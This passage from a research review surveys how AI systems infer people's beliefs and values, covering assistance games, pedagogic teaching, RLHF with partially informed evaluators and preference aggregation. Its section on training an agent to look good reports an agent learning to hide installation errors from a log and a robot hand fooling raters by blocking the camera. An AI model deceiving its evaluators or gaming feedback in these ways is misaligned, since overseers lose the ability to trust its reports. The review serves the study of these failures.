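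Fei and Zhao measured how well language models predict what a character in a story will do next. They wrote or collected 448 short stories in text, images or video, each with six possible next actions. In their method, a model describes the physical scene and everyone's state of mind, then works out what the character can observe. It simulates each action's result and scores how well the action fits the character's mind, the physical situation and social norms. The table gives average F1 scores for eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

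| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 |
| Majority vote of six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| Full method | 87.9 |
| Full method without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full method without the physical scene | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions. Their method's gain over direct answers supports this, as it was largest for stories about relationships between people, at 26 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 14 for stories about objects. But the version without mental states, which lost 12 points, did worse than a simple vote of six ordinary answers, so some of that loss may come from removing a part that the rest of the method was built around.

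The characters are also fictional, so the correct answers are annotators' judgements of what the characters would do. The scoring makes this problem worse by favouring socially appropriate actions and ruling out unsafe or illegal ones. Real people sometimes take unsafe or illegal actions, and these may be the ones an assistant most needs to predict.

### What each study tested

| Study | Next action | Belief | What the person values |
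|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Yes, with people | No | No |
| Strouse and colleagues | No, only team scores and preferred partners | No | No |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Used to choose a strategy; the trial measured scores and ratings | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, with artificial partners | No | No |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | No | In two constructed cases | Only which toy the user wanted first, in the same cases |
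| Fei and Zhao | Yes, for fictional characters | As a step towards predicting the action | As a step towards predicting the action |

None of these studies compared an agent's inference about a real person's belief with what that person said they believed. In the robot task, after the robot reported the swap, the experimenters could easily have asked participants where they now thought each toy was and compared their answers with the model's probabilities. Answers to a similar question about values would be harder to interpret, because participants may not have cared which toy should come first until they were asked.

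## Does agreement about beliefs lead to agreement about values?

An agent can infer what a person wants, and the person can infer what the agent thinks she wants. Success at one would seem to bring success at the other, because a person who knows what the agent has misunderstood can correct it. Researchers have studied this connection mainly through a game in which the agent aims only to give the person what she wants but doesn't know what that is.

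### A reward that only the person knows

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, usually an expert's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two problems with using it to align a robot with a person. A robot that adopted the reward of someone making coffee would want coffee for itself. And an expert who works efficiently is often a poor teacher, because she doesn't stop to explain the steps or show where the spare coffee is.

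Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game between a person and a robot, which can stand for any artificial agent. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the person's preference θ. Only the person knows θ, so the robot gains by learning what she prefers, and she gains by helping it learn. Many researchers now call games of this kind assistance games.

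The robot assigns a probability to each preference the person might have and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each of her actions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The robot watches the person make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot rules out every θ above 1/3, and its average estimate of θ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. A staple is then worth 5/6 on average, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average, rather than the mixed batch, worth 50.

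### Teaching by action

Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that the person likes staples slightly better. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas the mixed batch is worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

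This is teaching by action, in which a person chooses a less direct action because the robot can learn more from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated this kind of teaching in a navigation task with 500 random preferences. The robot learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from those of an expert who went to the most rewarding place and stayed there.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combines teaching with the noisily rational model of choice. In its simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and she waits instead of adding any. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it never works out that she wants soup. A robot that expects her to teach infers from the same behaviour that she does, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

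The table shows how often the two players cooked the right dish when there were four possible recipes.

| How rational the simulated person is | Robot assumes she ignores it | Robot expects her to teach |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These games are hard to solve because a planner may have to consider every rule linking the person's preferences to her actions. With four actions and ten recipes, there are about a million such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues avoided this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by calculating the person's reply to each robot plan directly. This also let them drop the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

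A robot that doesn't expect a person to teach it sometimes leaves that person with no way to correct it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example where the two players are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

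Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, so the probability rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way, they build the wrong shape. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3, even if it assumes she is perfectly rational.

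A robot that expects teaching can exceed this ceiling. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would put her block on top, because a block at the side might mislead the robot. A block at the side is therefore stronger evidence for the wide shape. If she expects the robot to choose noisily, with a coefficient of 1, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's formulas give the wide shape a probability of 0.31 when her β is 1, 0.71 when it is 5 and 0.95 when it is 10.

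They calculated this result without testing it on people, who may not teach as the model expects. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used recordings of 60 people crossing a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or carried a penalty. Some participants earned points only for their route. Others knew a learner would study their route, and earned a bonus based on the learner's score. When people weren't teaching, a robot that expected teaching was worse at inferring which colours were safe than a robot that didn't. It did no better than the other robot even when people were trying to teach.

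One reason is that people varied. The teaching model was a better description than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When simulated people varied this much, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This variation could explain only part of the result. A mixed model predicted people's actions better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and still be worse for inferring the preferences behind it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive to a person's signals, and so easier to correct, even if its model of the person is inaccurate.

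### Estimating what the robot believes

To teach well, a person usually has to know what the robot already believes. In the kitchen, waiting is a useful signal if the robot expects salad, but wastes a turn if it already expects soup. Fisac and colleagues treated the person's errors as noise in her choices and assumed that she could work out the robot's belief from its behaviour, which may be optimistic. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) modelled teachers who revise their estimate of a learner after each example. These teachers significantly overestimated how well the learner was doing unless it gave them feedback.

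Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, add the person's estimate to the game. If b_R is the robot's belief about her preference, then b_H(b_R) is what she thinks that belief is. Belief alignment here means that the two match. A particle filter maintains her estimate using 100 particles, each of which is one belief that the robot might hold. Each round has six steps:

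1. The robot takes the action with the highest expected value, given its belief about θ and the reply it predicts from the person.
2. The simulated person sees this action and chooses her own by the noisily rational rule. The value of each option depends on what she thinks the robot believes.
3. Both receive the reward, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The filter updates each particle as a robot with that belief would have updated after the previous round, then favours the particles that best explain the robot's latest action.
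5. The robot updates its own belief about θ from the person's action.
6. The person revises her estimate of the robot's belief to fit the new particles.

If the robot fetches spinach, for example, particles in which it expects salad gain weight relative to particles in which it expects soup. The filter can't distinguish between two beliefs that would lead the robot to the same action. After the last round, the robot treats the most probable θ as the person's real preference.

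Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks. In ChefWorld, both players choose ingredients and score when these match the dish the person has in mind. In GridWorld, they move around a grid with some points that she likes and others that she dislikes. The researchers compared their method with three others:

- ECIRL, based on Malik and colleagues' work, assumes that the person is perfectly rational.
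- ECIRL-R assumes that she is noisily rational but leaves out her estimate of the robot's belief.
- oDec-AIRL learns from the players' interaction without an explicit model of how she chooses.

Over ten runs, the new method's robot came closest on average to the person's true preference in both tasks. It also earned the most reward in the larger versions of ChefWorld, which had eight or ten recipes. ECIRL did worst because it misinterpreted the person's random mistakes.

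The comparison may overstate the benefit of estimating the robot's belief, because the simulated person did not behave the same way with every method. If a method didn't calculate the value of the two players' actions together, she chose by her own values and ignored the robot's actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a more helpful person rather than a better robot.

### Agreeing about a mistake

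Li and colleagues then varied the person's rationality, β, in ChefWorld over 500 rounds. The robot started with equal probabilities for all her possible preferences, and she started with a random estimate of the robot's belief. At β = 0.5, her choices were so random that her estimate never settled. At β = 1, 5 and 10, it came to match the robot's belief by about rounds 260, 140 and 80. The main comparison used β = 1 and ended at round 200, so her estimate probably did not fully match the robot's belief by then.

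More rational people thus reached belief alignment sooner, but this did not always leave the robot better informed. At β = 10, the robot ended up less confident in the person's true preference than at β = 5. The two players can agree on what the robot believes even when the robot is wrong about what the person wants. If Ruth is going to the pharmacy and her assistant displays "Ruth is going to the bakery", she knows what it believes, but the belief is wrong.

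To correct the robot, she has to act in ways that distinguish her real preference from the alternatives. Li and colleagues state this as a condition: for every wrong preference θ′, the sum over all her actions of

ln [P(action | true θ) / P(action | θ′)]

must grow without limit. If each action is twice as probable under her true preference as under a rival, ten actions multiply the odds in favour of the truth by 1,024. If her actions are equally probable under both, the odds never change, however well she understands the robot.

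A robot doesn't always need belief alignment to learn what someone wants, either. In the block example, the person should put her block at the side whatever the robot initially believes, so she can correct the robot without knowing its belief. A robot can also learn from someone who isn't thinking about the robot. Ruth may even believe her assistant has misunderstood her when it hasn't, and waste time correcting it.

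It is less clear why the robot learned less from the person with β = 10. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at producing actions that teach. But the person in their model values her actions partly for how well they inform the robot, so greater rationality should make her teach more reliably. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, success kept rising with the person's rationality, up to perfect rationality.

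A more likely explanation is that a very rational person nearly always takes the best action, and several preferences may share the same best action. If soup and salad both call for bread first, she will take bread whichever she wants. A less rational person will sometimes take tomatoes instead, and if she does this more often when she wants soup, the mistake is evidence that she wants soup. Similarly, the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation task did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. Fisac and colleagues avoided the problem because their robot expected the person to choose actions for what they would reveal about her preferences.

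Li and colleagues' robot can't interpret teaching as precisely, because it doesn't know what the person thinks it believes. It uses its own belief in place of her estimate of that belief, assuming the two will eventually match, which is also what the method is meant to achieve. Until they do, the robot can misread her. If she wrongly thinks it already expects soup, she will see no need to signal, and the robot may take the missing signal as evidence that she wants salad.

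The simulated people also chose by the same noisily rational rule that the robot used to interpret them. With real people, neither the rule nor β would be known in advance. The difference between β = 5 and β = 10 comes from one small simulated task, so it is weak evidence that real people can be too rational to teach well. Even without that result, Ruth's case is enough to show that belief alignment differs from value alignment.

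Two other simplifications matter for agents that serve people. All the beliefs in this game are about the person's preference, and neither player represents what she thinks about the world, so even complete belief alignment of this kind would not stop Ruth from walking to a closed pharmacy. Her preference is also fixed, so the robot converges on it but never has to track changes in it. If a robot started at even odds and saw ten actions that each favoured soup by two to one, it would need to see ten equally strong actions in favour of salad to return to even odds.

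Researchers could test belief alignment with real people by asking them what they think a robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) did this with a robot that could never learn which cup to pick up, whatever people told it. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes counting how often people wrongly think a robot has understood the rule they are teaching it.

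### Larger games and real people

The games so far have at most a few dozen possible preferences, except those where θ is a number or a list of numbers. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences in *AssistanceZero*. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct block change earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

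A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped, because most of the assistant's early attempts were wrong and it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates inferring the plan from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for good actions. With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained first to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate a human assistant built about 3%.

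Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player for training the assistant. Two learned to maximise reward, one of which was approximately noisily rational. These two predicted real people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. In ten minutes they finished almost the whole house, while people finished 80%. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. This is a reason to doubt that results for purely noisily rational people, such as those of Li and colleagues, would carry over to real people.

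Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a trial with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human assistant. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke others like them.

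These corrections show that an assistant can learn from what real people do without an explicit model of what those people think it believes. But the researchers chose the house, and the participants copied it from a transparent blueprint. The assistant inferred a fixed plan with a known right answer rather than anything the participants valued for their own reasons.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in a similar way, with a hidden task, a simulated user and another model to judge whether the assistant completed the task. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They gave a simulated user an aim taken from a real conversation and trained a small open model to help without telling it the aim. Judges who knew the aim scored the whole conversation.

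The paper compared assistants trained with two kinds of simulated user. One was a language model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on what real users had written. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the second, more realistic user won 58%. On a separate benchmark of real users' requests, using a larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement, while the largest realistic user produced the best assistant.

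The role-playing user had seemed adequate during training because the assistant's scores with it rose. But the assistant had adapted to a partner that behaved unlike real people, much as agents in self-play develop private conventions. Training with the realistic user helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, where the assistant has to find out what someone wants, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. However, the study measured which assistant people preferred, and people may prefer an answer because they are mistaken about the facts.

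## What can be learned about people's values when their own beliefs are wrong?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that had to learn to grasp a ball. Every so often, a person watched two video clips of the robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball. From the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball, so people approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

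The people giving feedback wanted the robot to grasp the ball and were mistaken only about whether it had. People give feedback on what they believe happened. A system that assumes the feedback is about what actually happened can learn the wrong values, even from people who know exactly what they want.

### Training an agent to look good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system ignores the possibility that the person giving it feedback has wrong beliefs. In the paper's model, the agent sees everything, but the human evaluator sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. She values each attempt by averaging over everything that might have happened, weighted by how probable she thinks each possibility is. Her comparisons are noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to choose the attempt she values more.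 Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good each attempt looked to her and trains the agent to maximise that.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5, a failure she knows about is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because she will discover it at a worse moment. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it did nothing, so she gives an empty log an expected value of −0.6.

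| What the agent does | Real average value | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | −0.5 | 2.2 |

Her feedback therefore favours hiding errors, even though it is the worst of the three. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. The reward is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive her or model her beliefs. With these numbers, hiding errors looks worse to her than showing them only if she believes that more than half of empty logs come from hidden failures.

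Suspicion can also lead to worse behaviour. In a second example, the log normally shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped the job. The agent then learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best, the first will show at least one of these two faults compared with the second, assuming that the same events always produce the same observations.

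People's preferences about an agent's behaviour can also depend on what they believe it will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, participants watched a video of the car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. The analysis excluded 121 of the 259 participants, mainly for failing attention checks, leaving 138. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. All three groups judged clips of the same kind, so the difference probably came from their beliefs about the car.

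### Working back from feedback to values

If a system knew what the evaluator believed, it could apply her feedback to that instead. It could then take praise for the robot hand as evidence that she likes grasping. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. They describe an outcome by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand". The real value of the outcome to a person is

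G = ⟨λ, R⟩

Here λ lists how much of each feature is really present, and R lists how much the person likes each feature. The angle brackets mean that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. The person's feedback is

⟨ε, R⟩

where ε lists how much of each feature she believes is present. For the robot hand, "the ball is in the hand" is 0 in λ but 1 in ε. A human belief model consists of the features, the rules that give λ and ε, and any known limits on R. Given the model and the feedback, the system has to work out R.

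This example simplifies one from Lang and Forré about code, using two features instead of four. Suppose Nora rates programs and cares only about whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. Programs A and B below both work and both have a security flaw, but she notices only the flaw in B.

| Program | Really present (works, flaw) | What Nora believes (works, flaw) | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
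| A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −5 |

Program A's rating shows that Nora values a working program at 4, but not how she values flaws, because that value is multiplied by zero. Values of +100 and −100 would fit the rating equally well, and more ratings of programs whose flaws she missed would not narrow the possibilities. Her rating of −5 for program B is 4 plus her value for a flaw, so that value is −9. The system can then calculate that program A is worth 4 − 9 = −5 to her, although she rated it 4. A system that assumed she noticed everything would have contradictory ratings for two programs with identical features.

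Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences between the true values of outcomes and any other values that would have produced the same feedback. A model is complete if there is no ambiguity. This can happen even if the person is sometimes wrong, as long as the features of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting combinations of features that she has at some point believed were present. In Nora's case, subtracting A from B leaves the flaw by itself. If she never noticed any flaw, no amount of feedback would reveal how much she minds flaws.

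Background knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories with four features, and the system normally needs ratings of four stories to work out her tastes. Given the background knowledge that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness, it needs only three ratings.

Nobody knows exactly which features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the other allows, even if it uses different features. A complete model that covers the person's true one leads to the right values. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one but less likely to be complete, because it always leaves at least as much ambiguity as a less flexible one.

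### Building belief models from foundation models

To build such models in practice, Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data. A foundation model's internal states would serve as the features. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in these states, so the model might cover a person's way of thinking without anyone listing her concepts.

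The method needs two versions of the model. One reads what the evaluator saw and represents what she believes, while the other reads everything and represents what happened. The system would learn R by predicting her feedback from the first version's states, then apply the same R to the second version's states.

The first version is the hard part. If the evaluator only lacks information, the system can use the same model but show it only what she saw. If she also misunderstands some of what she saw, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. The method depends on the model's internal states, which may still represent the truth even when the model gives the answers a mistaken person would give.

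Lang and Forré report no experiments, and no direct test of the proposal seems to have appeared since. The closest is a small 2024 simulation in which Lang and colleagues gave the system the evaluator's exact beliefs in the two software examples. They tried four cases where ordinary training failed. This led to the best policy in three, but ambiguity remained in the fourth. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

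Tests with people are scarce in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods for learning from preferences proposed between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than the methods' authors.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

In this theory, knowledge of what the person believes has to come from somewhere other than her feedback. This requirement is unavoidable, since Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot work out what someone values from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

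They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what she values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases, errors and false beliefs. If her policy is π, any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains her behaviour. Every possible R has a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any values.

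Take Ruth, who walks to a pharmacy that has already closed. The sensible explanation is that she wants medicine and is wrong about the closing time. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives at least four others:

- She values nothing, and this is simply what she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and values each thing she does for its own sake, including pulling on a locked door.
- She is perfectly irrational. She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.
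- She has the opposite of the values in the sensible explanation, along with a planner that reverses them before acting.

With Alice and the two boxes, the observer could tell the explanations apart by watching her look inside one. Further observation doesn't help here, because the proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and all five explanations still fit.

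Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour. The first three add very little to that, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are about the same length.

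The sensible explanation is probably longer than the first three, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. For instance, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step, that the sensible explanation is longer, but don't prove it. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

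Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. The noisily rational model already contains one, because a positive β rules out a person who always picks the worst option.

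Another response is to ask Ruth what she wants. Her answer is behaviour too, so the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much weaker than the assumption that they always act rationally. An experimenter can also control what someone sees, as in the story of Sally and the marble, and so have good evidence of what she believes before she acts. This requires assuming that people generally believe what they see, which few would reject. The proof shows that a system needs assumptions like these, but not whether modest ones are enough.

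### How accurate does the model of a person have to be?

Any model of how people make mistakes will be partly wrong. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, assuming the wrong bias did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one case, a person goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better, more distant one. An observer that treats her as noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

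Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that even small errors in the model of how a person chooses can, in the worst case, lead to disastrous errors in the values inferred. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, one can invent a person whose choices differ from the model as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, because she departs from the model only at the exact actions that were recorded.

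Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her must never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the average squared error in her inferred values has an upper limit proportional to the average error in the model of her choices.

They showed that when the model is wrong about how the person thinks the world works, the limit is proportional to the size of that mistake multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore very weak in tasks where distant rewards matter, although the actual error may be far below the limit.

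Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer that expected nearly perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number. The mathematical results also assume that the correct model of a person would identify her values, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

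Lang and colleagues proved that when evaluators see only part of what happened, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. But when a model is close to being ambiguous, a small error in the beliefs can cause a large error in the values. If the system takes Nora's belief in program B's flaw to be 0.9 when it was 1, it infers a value for flaws of −10 instead of −9. If she had only faintly suspected the flaw, with a belief of 0.1, she would have rated the program 3.1. Overestimating that belief by the same 0.1, at 0.2, would lead the system to infer a value of −4.5, half the true size.

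Errors can also enter earlier, through the model of the environment. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a wrong model leads to wrong beliefs about the environment's hidden state, and these beliefs distort the features from which the system learns the reward.

More accurate beliefs don't always make a person's feedback more useful. Dandekar and colleagues used feedback from simulated evaluators to train agents on a grid with a cliff. The agents sometimes moved at random, and the evaluators made different assumptions about how often this happened. When agents moved at random half the time, evaluators who assumed the correct rate produced a higher average score (−7.4) than those who assumed the agents never moved at random (−8.5). When the rate was only 10%, assuming no random moves produced a higher score (3.1) than assuming the correct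 rate (1.5).

### What people want, or what they would want if they knew more

Even if a system has inferred everything correctly, and knows that Nora gave program A a 4 although it is worth −5 to her, it still has to decide whether to write more programs like it. Lang and Forré settle this by defining G in terms of the features that are really present, so G reflects what Nora would want if she knew the facts and her tastes stayed the same. Hardly anyone would object to that standard in the case of the robot hand, since the evaluators would have withdrawn their praise as soon as they saw the scene from the side.

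The argument for following informed preferences is that people usually ask for things as a means to something else. If Ruth orders a taxi to the pharmacy and it is closed, taking her there does what she said but defeats her purpose. The argument against is that nobody has observed her informed preferences. The agent has to infer them from a model of her beliefs, and if the model is wrong, the agent will override a sound decision. Even if the model is right, Ruth may be entitled to make some mistakes. Suppose she refuses a medicine because she believes it is harmful. An agent that is sure she is wrong could reason that a better-informed Ruth would take it, but most people would object if the agent then slipped the medicine into her food.

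The meaning of "better informed" is also unclear. Lang and Forré's formula corrects ε and keeps R fixed, but learning can change what people like as well as what they believe. Someone who learns how a favourite food is made may lose her taste for it. If the order of questions can change the values people report, the order in which they learn facts may change the values they end up with, in which case there would be no single set of informed preferences to find. Armstrong and Mindermann mention several philosophical proposals that remain underdefined and disputed, including reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until the two agree. They also compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Similarly, data about Ruth can't establish which version of her preferences an agent should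 follow, so its designer has to decide.

When there is time, the agent can often avoid the choice by telling Ruth that the pharmacy is closed. Once she knows, what she wants and what she would want if informed are the same on that point, and the decision is still hers. Telling her also changes her beliefs, which gives the agent some power over what she wants. Her response can reveal a mistake in the agent's model. If she still sets off for the pharmacy, she may never have been going there for medicine.

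## What happens when many agents serve people who disagree?

Telling Ruth that the pharmacy has closed corrects a factual mistake. But people who agree on the facts can still want different things, and then an agent that serves all of them has no single view to track. Even if it knows exactly what each person thinks, it has to decide how to combine their wishes.

### How the majority's favourite can lose

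Suppose five neighbours share a courtyard, and their building's assistant has to choose whether it closes at midnight, ten o'clock or eight o'clock. Three neighbours rank midnight first, ten o'clock second and eight o'clock last. The other two rank ten o'clock first, eight o'clock second and midnight last. Borda counting, a voting rule, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Midnight gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, ten o'clock gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and eight o'clock gets 2 × 1 = 2. Ten o'clock wins, although three of the five neighbours prefer midnight.

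*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours as the options, to show what can happen when developers train a language model on many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually scores answers without regard to who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks the answers exactly as Borda counting does if there are unlimited comparisons, every pair is compared equally often and the scores have no limits.

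If the neighbours' comparisons were the training data, the reward model would score ten o'clock highest. It would predict that people choose ten over midnight 58% of the time, when the actual figure is 40%. The model makes this error because it gives each option a single score, which has to fit all the comparisons. Ten scores higher than midnight because it beats eight every time, while midnight beats eight only 60% of the time.

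Real training differs from this ideal case. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers often reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the scores. This ranks options by how many majority contests they win, so midnight would come first. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore change whose preference prevails.

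Ten o'clock is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Pooled training can also fail a minority badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such data.

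Pooling also hides the reasons for a disagreement. Two of the neighbours might rank midnight last only because they wrongly believe courtyard noise reaches the bedrooms. Correcting that belief could end the dispute, but no one could detect it from a pooled score alone.

### What followed

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would reveal disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range preferred it for 13% and was nearly as good as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. But the raters' disagreement came from their instructions, so the experiment did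 not test whether the method can represent people with different values.

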